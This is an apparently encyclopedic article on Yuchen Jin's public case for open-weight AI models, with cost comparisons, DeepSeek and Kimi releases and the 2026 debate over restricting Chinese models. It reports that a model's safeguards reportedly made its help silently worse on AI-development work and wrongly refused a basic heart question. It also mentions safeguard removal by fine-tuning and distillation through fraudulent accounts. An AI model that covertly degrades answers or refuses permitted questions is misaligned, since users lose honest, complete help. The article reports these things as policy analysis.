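# Yuchen Jin's public case for open-weight AI models and against restricting them

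## Who Yuchen Jin is and what publishing a model's weights means

Yuchen Jin is an AI systems engineer who comments on AI on the social network X, as @Yuchenj_UW. Systems engineers in this field mostly work on making models run quickly and cheaply, rather than on designing them. Jin co-founded the computing company Hyperbolic, served as its chief technology officer, and now works at Databricks, which sells data and AI software to businesses. On X, Jin argues that AI developers should let other people download their models, and opposes efforts to restrict this. People worried about AI safety answer that nobody can take back a dangerous model once it has been released.

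Most of Jin's posts on the subject are short, so a reader has to piece the case together from remarks Jin made months apart, usually about a newly released model.

### From internet routing to Hyperbolic

Jin earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Washington in 2021. The university's Allen School lists Arvind Krishnamurthy as adviser and gives the dissertation's title as *Systems for Analyzing Routing Policies and Localizing Faults in the Internet*. The dissertation was on networking, but Jin also worked on AI during the doctorate. A company profile published by Hyperbolic (2024) describes three internships in that period and a project at ByteDance's AI lab to speed up model training by automatically adjusting how large a step each round of training takes.

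After graduating, Jin joined OctoML, a start-up later known as OctoAI, and led a project there called Relax. Relax is part of Apache TVM, an open-source compiler that translates AI models into instructions for particular chips. Six OctoML engineers worked on Relax, alongside contributors from Amazon's cloud business, the chipmaker Qualcomm and several universities. Relax was meant to let one model run on many kinds of chip, a practical problem because most of the fast software for running language models worked only on NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

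Hyperbolic grew out of the shortage of those chips. McGrath (2024) reports in *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round* that Jin founded the company in 2022 with the mathematician Jasper Zhang. It bought unused GPU time from data centres and individual owners and sold it to developers. It also gave developers access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and was planning a blockchain token that customers would use to pay for the processors.

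In the 2024 profile, Jin traces the idea behind the business to a blog post and calls reading it "a eureka moment". The post, from the TVM community and Jin's former employer, showed Llama 2, the language model Meta released in 2023, running on a consumer graphics card made by AMD, NVIDIA's smaller rival. The description fits MLC's *Making AMD GPUs competitive for LLM inference* (2023) almost exactly. MLC's post reports that an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX ran the two smaller versions of Llama 2, with 7 and 13 billion weights, at 80% of the speed of NVIDIA's RTX 4090. Both cards have 24 GB of memory, and the AMD card was 40% cheaper. The post gives a 10% margin of error for its figures. The test used a single user and a one-token prompt, so it is weak evidence of how well the card would serve many users at once. Jin concluded that if ordinary cards could run useful models, millions of gaming machines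 could supply computing power.

The demonstration probably changed what Jin thought Hyperbolic could do, rather than prompting anyone to start the company. MLC published it in August 2023, about a year after Hyperbolic began, and the profile places the moment in the company's "early days". In May 2024, Hyperbolic (2024) announced that Reynold Xin, a co-founder of Jin's next employer, Databricks, had become an adviser.

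### What a downloader gets

A language model is, physically, a very long list of numbers called weights. Training starts with weights that produce gibberish and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the output is useful. To answer a question, a computer turns it into numbers, runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and turns the result back into text. Someone who has the weights and the code that applies them has everything needed to run the model.

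A closed lab keeps its best weights on its own servers and sells access through an app or a paid interface. Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, under a licence that may set conditions. "Open source" is a stricter term. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, an open-source AI system must come with all the necessary code, data and parameters (weights and similar numbers). Kimi K3, a very large model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, shows the difference. An outsider can run and modify K3, but NVIDIA lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as undisclosed, so an outsider couldn't rebuild it or check what went into it. Moonshot itself calls K3 "open weight", and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the company credit for that. People on X often use "open source"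 for any model they can download.

Someone who downloads a model's weights can do several things that a closed lab's customer cannot. They can keep their data private. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines so that no patient record leaves the building. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change what it does. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a paper that favours restricting the most capable models, acknowledges both benefits and also mentions languages and subjects that the big companies serve badly.

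Someone who downloads a model's weights can also record every intermediate number the model computes, while a closed lab's customer sees only the output. This helps researchers study why a model behaves as it does, and it can help engineers make the model faster. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the maintainers of vLLM, a free program for running models, describes a small helper model that the company Inferact trained on K3's internal states. The helper guesses several words ahead, K3 checks the guesses in one pass, and output for a single user rises from 118 to 370 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nobody could build this particular helper for a model they could reach only through a paid interface.

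Anyone who downloads a model's weights also keeps the model. Databricks will stop serving OpenAI's GPT-5 on December 11, 2026, and customers whose products rely on it there will have to change models or find another seller. If Moonshot shut down tomorrow, every existing copy of K3 would still work.

The basic safety objection starts from the same powers. Developers train their models to refuse help with serious harm, and closed labs add filters and watch their servers for abuse. A person who holds the weights can train the refusals away and leave the filters out, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges this much easier than removing the safeguards of a closed model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The developer also cannot see what happens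 on other people's machines. Hidden marks in a model's output or weights may help to trace copies, but they are harder to preserve once users can alter the model, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still rates monitoring after release as underdeveloped. A closed lab that discovers a hazard can patch its model or switch it off. A developer who has published the weights cannot do this to copies already released, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats such a release as irreversible and emphasizes what developers do beforehand. The objection is about a minority of users, since most have neither the skill nor the wish to remove safeguards. One partial remedy is to leave dangerous subjects out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that this resists tampering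 better than later fixes do, but rates the available techniques as immature overall. These works all discuss open weights in general and do not respond to Jin.

### "Open source does not mean open access"

Both the benefits and the objection depend on downloaders being able to run the model. Hyperbolic used the slogan "Open source does not mean open access" to argue that they often can't, because a few large data centres control the necessary processors.

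A computer needs the weights in fast memory to run a model at a reasonable speed. The memory they take up is the number of weights times the size of each one. Llama 2 7B has about 7 billion weights, so at 16 bits (two bytes) each, they need 14 GB. Engineers can round each weight to 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy, which cuts this to 3.5 GB. Either version fits on the 24 GB card from the AMD demonstration. The 13-billion-weight version needs about 26 GB at 16 bits, which is too much for the card, but only 6.5 GB at 4 bits. MLC even got the 4-bit 7B model running on a Steam Deck, a handheld games console, so publishing the weights of models this size came pretty close to letting anyone run them.

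The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion weights, already in a 4-bit format. At half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 TB. The download is larger, partly because the format stores extra scaling numbers alongside the weights. Hyperstack, a company that rents out processors, measured the files at 1,560.94 GB, or about 1.56 TB. An NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB of memory, so it takes at least twenty H100s just to hold the weights. The model also needs working memory for the conversation in progress.

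K3 uses only a fraction of its weights at a time, which reduces computation but not memory use. The model consists largely of 896 "experts", or blocks of weights, and selects 16 of them for each token, so each step uses only 104 billion weights. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

| Model and format | Weights | Memory for the weights | Smallest plausible home |
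|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 16-bit | 7 billion | 14 GB | One 24 GB consumer card |
| Llama 2 7B, 4-bit | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | One consumer card, or a handheld console |
| Kimi K3, as published | 2.8 trillion | about 1,560 GB | Twenty 80 GB processors, before working memory |

In practice the requirement is higher than twenty. Hyperstack used 32 H100s across four machines, at $64 an hour. On newer hardware, vLLM's engineers found that the model "can barely fit" on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 processors, and needs at least sixteen of the earlier B200s. Some downloaders have shrunk it further. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the experts to about 2.5 bits per weight so that the model fits on one machine with eight H200s, which is still far more powerful than a gaming PC.

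So most people who use the largest open models will use them through an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its own hardware and charges for each token. Willison found seven providers offering K3 when Moonshot published the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output. A provider is much cheaper for a single user. Renting Hyperstack's 32 processors for an hour costs $64, which would buy about 4.3 million tokens of output from a provider. One person generating output nonstop at vLLM's basic speed of 118 tokens a second would use about 425,000 tokens in that hour, for which a provider would charge a little over $6. These figures leave out input, which can be a large part of the bill for coding work. Renting the machines makes sense only for somebody who has enough users to keep them busy, or who badly needs the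 privacy.

Using an open model through a provider gives up some of the benefits of openness. The user's data goes to the provider, and fine-tuning or inspection depends on what the provider offers. The protection against withdrawal mostly remains, because a user whose provider drops K3 can go to another. Reliance on providers also weakens the safety objection, though less than one might hope. A provider can monitor its customers and cut them off, so someone can observe ordinary use of a very large open model. But $64 an hour is not much of an obstacle to a determined group with some money, and a group that rents bare processors can run whatever version of the model it likes.

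### The commercial interest

Hyperbolic's slogan holds true, at least for the largest models, but it was also an advertisement. If open models are valuable and most people can't run them, then most people need a company like Hyperbolic to do it. Each good open release also gave Hyperbolic a new model to host without paying to train it. In December 2024 the company reported that its hosting service had 40,000 developers and handled more than a billion tokens a day, and that it had raised $20 million in total from investors (Hyperbolic, 2024). Jin marked the funding round with a first-person post, Hyperbolic's *From the CTO*, which calls open-source AI "critical to the future of the field" and then describes the two things the company sold, computing power and access to open models.

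Databricks has a similar but more mixed interest. It hosts K3 for paying customers and advertises it as costing 50–72% less per task than comparable closed models, but the same platform also sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Databricks benefits when customers have many models to choose from and would lose something if open ones disappeared, but its business doesn't depend on closed labs failing.

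Jin's financial interest doesn't determine whether K3 fits on a gaming card or whether an open model matches a closed one on some task. Jin was also leading an open-source compiler project before Hyperbolic existed, and may well have gone into the business because of views already held. But someone who sells access to open models will tend to notice the releases that went well, and has less reason to dwell on misuse or on the tasks where closed models are ahead. For example, Jin's funding post cites a 145% gain in output speed over vLLM. The gain may be real, but it is for one small Llama model on one AMD chip. The same post includes the claim that open models can rival closed ones and in some cases surpass them. That depends on the models and the date, so a reader can check it against test results from the time. Closed labs' warnings about open weights deserve the same scrutiny, since those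 labs sell the competing product.

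## Jin's case for open releases, from Llama to DeepSeek and Qwen

Although Jin supports open releases, Jin criticized Llama 4, then the latest in Meta's line of open-weight models, within two days of its release in April 2025. Meta had published two versions, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, April 5, and promised a third with 2 trillion weights. AI News' *Llama 4's Controversial Weekend Release* (2025), an issue of a newsletter summarizing AI developers' online discussions, records Jin's complaint that the model generated slop, meaning bland, low-quality text.

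Jin also took up a more serious accusation, made in an anonymous post in Chinese, that Meta's managers had suggested mixing questions from public tests into the later stages of training. This would raise the model's scores without making it more useful. On April 7 Jin pointed to a Reddit thread and wrote that if Meta had really trained Llama 4 this way to maximize its scores, "it's fucked". The Current, another newsletter, reprinted his post. Meta flatly denied the allegation, and Jin was right to write "if", because nobody had substantiated it.

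There was better evidence for a milder charge. Meta earned Llama 4's high ranking on LMArena, a site where people vote between two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, with an "experimental" version that wasn't the one it let people download. A study described in *Alibaba outdoes itself with latest open models* alleges that Meta privately tried 27 variants on the site before the release and published only the best one's score. LMArena disputed the study. Picking the best of 27 inflates a score even if all 27 are equally good, because some will score higher by luck.

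Open weights made this easier to catch, because anyone could download the released version and test it. It did badly on Aider, an independent coding test. Outsiders can also test a closed model through its paid interface, but they have to trust the lab to keep serving the same model.

Jin's next recorded post on a big open release came on May 28, 2025. According to AI News' *a quiet day* (2025), Jin noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a new version of R1, its model trained to reason at length before answering, but the post contained no argument. Other companies were already hosting the update, R1-0528, that day. A day later, DeepSeek's test results put it roughly level with the leading closed models, and AI News (2025) cited the testing firm Artificial Analysis's view that China had taken the lead in open weights from the US and Europe.

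### OpenAI's open model

In June 2025 Jin predicted that OpenAI's coming open-weight model would beat one of the models then in ChatGPT, and that Meta would need time to catch up. OpenAI planned to release the model in July but postponed it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, made the same point when he said "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder, *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns*, 2025).

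In a July 13 post quoted by Gizmodo (2025), Jin rejected a rumour that OpenAI had actually been embarrassed by Kimi K2, a strong open model that Moonshot AI released on the day of Altman's announcement. Jin had heard that OpenAI's model was much smaller than K2 and "super powerful", but that the company had found a big problem just before release, for a "frankly absurd" reason that Jin couldn't disclose.

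The post is poor evidence of what Jin thinks about delaying a release for safety. As Gizmodo quotes it, Jin calls the cause of the problem absurd but doesn't object to testing a model before release. His account is also hearsay, and it doesn't contradict Altman, since a company could find a serious fault while running safety tests.

OpenAI published the model in August 2025 as gpt-oss, in two sizes. The larger has about 117 billion weights, compared with K2's trillion, so Jin was right about the size. In OpenAI's tests, it performed about as well as o4-mini, a small reasoning model then in ChatGPT, and better on competition mathematics. Jin's prediction was about right, although "one of the models in ChatGPT" was not a very demanding standard.

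The delay also allowed some outside scrutiny. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to estimate how much harm somebody could do with gpt-oss after training it further. OpenAI published which of the reviewers' recommendations it had followed and why. But the review left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the result. This is a normal use of an open model, but it would be worrying if the retraining happened to teach the model something dangerous.

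Jin was also right that Meta would need time. Lv (2026), in *China's AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*, reports that Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer in August 2026, sixteen months after Llama 4, and planned to publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had announced in November 2025 that he planned to leave at the end of the year, and Jin linked his departure to Llama 4's failure. The link is plausible but indirect. LeCun's research group, FAIR, was separate from the organisation that built Llama 4, and he had said in April 2025 that FAIR was working on designs to succeed today's language models. He might well have left even if Llama 4 had succeeded.

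### Price and control for developers

Downloadable models matter partly because developers pay less and depend less on a single supplier. The most famous example is the original R1, from January 2025. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a closed reasoning model that R1 roughly matched in mathematics. AI News' *DeepSeek R1* (2025) puts the overall saving at 27 to 50 times, depending on the kind of token. The gap hasn't closed since. Lv finds that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a seventh as much as Grok 4.6, a closed model released on the same day in August 2026.

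DeepSeek made R1 cheap by engineering it to run efficiently and choosing a low price, and a closed lab could have done both. Publishing the weights makes it hard for the developer to raise the price later, because any company with enough processors can sell the same model for less. This protection depends on competition among those companies, and fewer of them will be able to offer a model that needs dozens of processors.

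The gain in control is easier to demonstrate. In September 2026 DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and retired its flagship model, V4-Pro. The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model* reports that the new model would handle all requests for V4-Pro. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash is better and cheaper, but a business that has spent months adjusting its product to V4-Pro's behavior can keep using the old model because its weights are public.

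Open releases differ in what their licences allow. DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, which permits nearly anything, including using a model's outputs to train another model. Llama 4's licence was much narrower, and developers complained that it shut out people and companies based in the European Union.

A low price and a generous licence don't help a company whose lawyers or security staff won't allow the model. Nathan Lambert, who works on the American open model OLMo, argues that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen models because they come from China. Willison (2025), in *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, attributes the problem to undisclosed training data. A file of weights on a company's own machine can't send anything back to its maker, but without seeing the data, nobody can rule out that the model has learned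 to put security holes in the code it writes.

Lambert gives no count of these companies and admits having a stake in the alternatives. The point still seems right to both me-too sceptics and enthusiasts for at least one large customer. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that a US order now restricts DeepSeek in federal civilian procurement.

 Other buyers have been less cautious. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, calls Chinese open-weight models "unavoidable" in global competition. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* gives the brief's figures, which come from Hugging Face, the main site for downloading models:

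- In September 2025, Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models.
- In the same month, 63% of newly uploaded fine-tuned models were built on Chinese ones.
- From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of all downloads and American developers 15.8%.

Lambert and the Stanford researchers can both be right. A download costs nothing and needs nobody's approval, so students, hobbyists and start-ups can raise the download counts while banks avoid the models. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because a company that serves a million people may download a model once, while an automated script may download it every night. The share of fine-tuned models is better evidence, since someone had to work on each one, but it doesn't show how many of them are used.

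### Something for researchers to build on

DeepSeek also gave researchers six smaller models alongside R1, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples prepared with R1. It could do this because Alibaba and Meta had published the weights of Qwen and Llama. The smallest of the six has 1.5 billion weights and can run on an ordinary laptop, yet it beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much larger closed models, on mathematics tests.

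In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), the AI researcher Huan Sun suggests that R1 may have inspired almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded when it succeeds. But much of this influence came from DeepSeek's description of its method, which a closed lab could also have published. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) welcomes the chance to examine the model but notes that it isn't truly open source without the training data.

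The missing training data can cause problems. In May 2025 researchers were discussing a finding that Qwen models improved under reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random, while other models didn't. If random rewards work, an experiment in which Qwen improves may reveal very little about the method being tested. AI News quotes one researcher asking how anyone could know whether the papers that relied on Qwen had found anything. Open weights let people discover the problem by running the same experiment on several models. They also helped cause it, because so many researchers had picked the same convenient model, and nobody outside Alibaba could check its training data for an explanation.

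Companies also build on open models, which can help a well-funded newcomer get started quickly. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, largely followed the design of DeepSeek-V3 for its first model, Inkling, and used data generated by Kimi K2.5 and other open models early in its fine-tuning. According to TMTPost's *沿用DeepSeek架构，美国大模型开始抄中国作业*, Inkling still trailed Kimi and the Chinese model GLM on several tests and cost more to use.

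### Pressure on closed labs

Altman's explanation of gpt-oss is the best evidence that open releases change what closed labs do. He told reporters that without it the world would mostly have been built on Chinese open models, and that this "was a factor in our decision, for sure", though not the only one (Fortune, 2025). Baidu, whose chief executive had argued for closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, and the Stanford researchers attributed the release to competition from open models.

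Both companies responded by publishing some weights. It is harder to show that open models forced prices down. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) describes some of the smartest software in the world as "rapidly becoming a commodity", and Lv expects closed labs to come under pressure on prices and profits. Those expectations are reasonable, but prices could also fall because closed labs compete with each other and because their costs drop as chips and software improve. Timing can mislead, too. OpenAI released a cheaper reasoning model, o3-mini, eleven days after R1, which looks like a response, but it had announced o3-mini in December.

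Open models also have to be close to the best closed ones to put much pressure on closed labs. The Decoder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. A model seven months behind is good enough to summarize invoices, but it may not satisfy a customer who needs the strongest coding model available, and a closed lab can keep charging that customer a high price.

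### One eighty-third of the cost

Jin made a much bolder comparison in October 2026, saying that a new version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had scored 77 on the coding test DeepSWE, matching Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at one eighty-third of the cost. If that holds for coding work in general, most people would seem to have little reason to pay for Opus 5.

The score is believable. In September, DeepSeek had reported 74.2 for the original V4.1-Flash and 74.0 for Opus 5, so 77 would be a modest improvement. But DeepSWE is a small test. *DeepSWE claims to measure agents better* puts it at 113 tasks from 91 software projects, so each task is worth nearly a point. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of programming work, a score of 77 has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. "Matched" is a fair word for a three-point difference, but the test could easily miss a real gap of several points.

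It also covers only one kind of work. The Next Web reports that V4.1-Flash rivalled Opus 5 on coding but trailed it on hard reasoning. Scores on DeepSWE can also change very quickly. Lv reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 12.8 in its preview version and 62.7 in the official one. DeepSeek may have made the model much better at programming in general or mainly at this type of task, and the score alone doesn't show which.

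The cost is trickier, because there are at least two things to measure. Price per token is what the seller advertises. Price per finished task also depends on how many tokens the model uses and how often it succeeds:

cost per finished task = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a user can spot a failure and try again. An open model that charges $1 per million tokens, uses 2 million per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $4 per finished task on average. A closed model that charges $10 per million tokens, but uses only half a million per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, costs $6.25. The closed model is ten times as expensive per token but only about 1.6 times as expensive per finished task. If a programmer also has to check every attempt, at $5 each, the closed model becomes cheaper, because it needs 1.25 attempts on average and the open one needs two.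 A finished task then costs $12.50 with the closed model and $14 with the open one.

Token use does vary this much. R1-0528 averaged 23,000 tokens per question on a math competition, up from 12,000 for the original R1. At the same price per token, each answer cost nearly twice as much.

V4 Flash 0731, an earlier DeepSeek model, cost about $0.028 per task on a summer 2026 chart by Artificial Analysis that Willison describes. The stronger models on the chart, including Opus 5, cost between $0.40 and $3, or roughly 14 to 107 times as much. Jin's ratio of 83 falls inside that range, so it isn't outlandish even as a comparison of cost per task. But every model at the expensive end also scored higher than V4 Flash.

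The other measurement is less favorable to DeepSeek. Together AI, which sells access to open models, made 900 attempts at DeepSWE tasks with V4 Flash 0731 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. AInauten's *DeepSeek-V4 Flash 0731 vs GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE* reports that Luna's first-attempt success rate was 14 points higher, while DeepSeek solved 4.8 times as many tasks per dollar. That is a big saving for anyone running thousands of routine jobs, but it is far below 83-fold. The result doesn't refute Jin, who compared DeepSeek with Opus 5 rather than Luna, but it shows how much the multiple depends on which closed model is used. Jin had a reason to choose a flattering comparison, since Jin's post also announced that the DeepSeek model was now available on Databricks.

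## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

Jin's October comparison praised a Chinese model, and American officials had spent part of that summer considering whether to restrict Chinese models. The argument that followed mixed at least four proposals that would affect open releases in very different ways. Jin has only a small recorded part in it, and the main replies from people worried about safety address the general case for open weights rather than Jin.

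### From copied answers to a possible ban

In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. The company's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Jin criticized Anthropic, a closed lab, on June 8–9, when it released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected customers, but Fable 5 has filters that send some questions about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model. According to AINews (2026), Jin complained that Fable 5 wouldn't answer "What does the heart do?" Jin also shared a result in the model's favor, posting that it had scored 80.3% on the coding test SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

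The heart question was an obvious false alarm, and other people hit similar ones. Anthropic said the filters affected fewer than 5% of sessions, while Artificial Analysis triggered them on about 8% of its tasks, mostly scientific ones. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who admired the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger happy for launch".

Jin's post, as AINews reports it, doesn't mention open weights. Other people drew the connection to open weights, mostly because of a different safeguard. When Fable 5 detected work on building advanced language models, Anthropic might make the model's help worse without telling the user. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison (2026) disliked the idea of a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Nathan Lambert accused the labs of pulling up the ladder behind them. Willison reports that Anthropic apologized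 within days and promised to make the safeguard visible, but didn't drop it.

Then, on June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the controls ended on June 30 and access returned on July 1. DeepLearning.AI's *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* describes businesses and governments hurrying to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. Chinese models were already popular. Fortune (2026) reported on June 16 that they had taken the top four places the previous week on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models.

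That same day the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a model with 753 billion weights, under the permissive MIT licence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the big AI labs, called it "the ultimate culmination" of what he had argued for three years. The Chinese-language site traeai, which collects posts about AI, lists Marcus's post on its page about Jin, with a summary that open models have entered a price war and that companies will build on them faster. This business point fits Jin's interest in cheap models, but the listing shows no comment by Jin, so it isn't evidence that he agreed with Marcus or even replied.

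Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. K3's licence is more restrictive than Z.ai's. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its total revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeds $20 million over any 12 months. The limit counts all revenue, not just revenue from K3, so it covers practically every big cloud company, including Jin's employer. The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, only required large businesses to display the model's name.

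K3's arrival revived efforts within the Trump administration to restrict Chinese models. On July 24, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an industry letter against restrictions. PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* lists Meta, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral among the signatories. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. In Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026), Michele Catasta of the coding company Replit, which also signed, said that a ban would "create an awful precedent" and that Chinese models put welcome pressure on prices.

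Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. No known post by Jin addresses the February accusations, the export controls, the possible ban or the letter.

### Four different measures

A government could forbid developers to publish weights, which would end open releases wherever it could enforce the rule. But an American law wouldn't bind Moonshot, and Americans could still download K3 from a server abroad, so the law would mostly stop American developers from publishing.

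The US government could instead forbid American companies to use Chinese models. Moonshot could still publish its models, and hobbyists and criminals could still download them, but banks and cloud companies would have to stop using them. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, quotes an Axios report on how officials had previously considered doing this. One idea was to put Chinese labs on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a licence. Another was to let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Few companies would host a model on those terms, so Mowshowitz calls this a de facto ban. A milder option was to publicize possible back doors in the models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, predicted something similar and thought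 vague official warnings would be enough to scare off regulated companies.

Punishing distillation is a separate matter, because closed models can also be made by distillation. The effect on open releases depends on the punishment. If closed labs get better at blocking fraudulent accounts, Chinese developers can still publish weights, but their models may improve more slowly. If US sanctions barred companies from dealing with Moonshot, a large American host couldn't sign the agreement that K3's licence requires, so the penalty for copying would in effect ban it from hosting the model. The industry letter defends distillation as "a widely used technique", a passage Willison found surprising. Its signatories want policymakers to distinguish distillation from misappropriation.

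The fourth measure is to test every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. Testing alone would only delay an open release. But if a model that fails can't be published, the rule bans publishing the most dangerous models, and how strict the ban is depends on where the government sets the pass mark.

Jin's arguments about price and performance apply most directly to a ban on use. If DeepSeek's model does a job as well as Opus 5 for a fraction of the price, an American company forbidden to use it loses the saving. The arguments also count against a general ban on publication. They have little bearing on distillation. A cheap model is just as useful to its buyer if its developer copied from Claude, but that doesn't settle whether the copying was fair to Anthropic or whether the developer could have done as well without it. The arguments also don't make a case against testing,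 and neither did Jin's July 2025 post on OpenAI's delayed model.

### Amodei, Mowshowitz and Alexander

Three of the most detailed replies to supporters of open weights come from people who oppose a ban or don't ask for one. None of them mentions Jin by name.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the company's position on July 27. Anthropic calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says it has never advocated a ban. Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the US has and use it for conquest or repression. That could happen whether or not the model is open, and a model trained in secret for the Chinese army might be the most dangerous of all.

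Amodei's second fear is that models will be misused, particularly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, or will act against their developers' wishes. He thinks open models may be riskier here, partly because released weights can't be withdrawn. But he says a ban on use by American businesses wouldn't help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He concedes that such a ban would protect companies like his from competition.

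Amodei therefore asks for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The letter's signatories argue that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. He wants tests to settle the question for each model, and accepts that new training methods may make open models safer. He also admits that testing would have to be global and include China. That is still a long way off. Mowshowitz notes that Moonshot didn't submit K3 to the White House's voluntary 30-day review.

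Amodei calls harmless open models a public good, but the statement doesn't specify what should happen to the others or what follows if a model fails a test. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, calls his position ambiguous for roughly this reason, since the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

Mowshowitz is mainly arguing with people who see each new Chinese release as proof that America has lost its lead. He thinks that when a good model does well on some test, commentators forget that the closed labs have unreleased models and will soon publish better ones. Before K3's weights came out, he estimated that it was at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess was six. He expected its test scores to overstate its ability, because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort and many of the tests were too easy to separate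 the top models.

*Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, makes the opposite complaint: many influential commentators have an incentive to play down open models. Later evidence gives that side some support. In October, Willison reported that Artificial Analysis had scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 but ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. Moonshot had promised to release the model's weights by November 4. A combined test score doesn't settle Mowshowitz's doubts about test scores, but it makes a fixed six-month lead harder to assume.

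Mowshowitz also has a political complaint about the loudest defenders of open models, whom he identifies with the campaign against California's failed safety bill SB 1047. He says they treat even a prediction of limits on Chinese models as attempted regulatory capture, and Ball got a lot of abuse for making one. Yet according to Mowshowitz, the bills proposed by people worried about AI safety all took care to spare open models as far as possible, while the White House was considering something far blunter. His description fits some people on X, but it doesn't apply to someone who has made only the economic argument, and nothing in Jin's recorded posts places Jin in that group.

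He opposes the ban, although he would consider keeping Chinese models out of critical infrastructure. He gave about a 10% chance that people would regret allowing K3's release, and about a 2% chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake.

Alexander is more sympathetic to the open side than either of them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that an open model is the only kind a user can really own. He thinks that if AI becomes central to life, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". He weighs this against criminals' use of the same models for hacking, harassment or terrorism. He doubts that open weights will last, but he wouldn't spend effort on banning them now.

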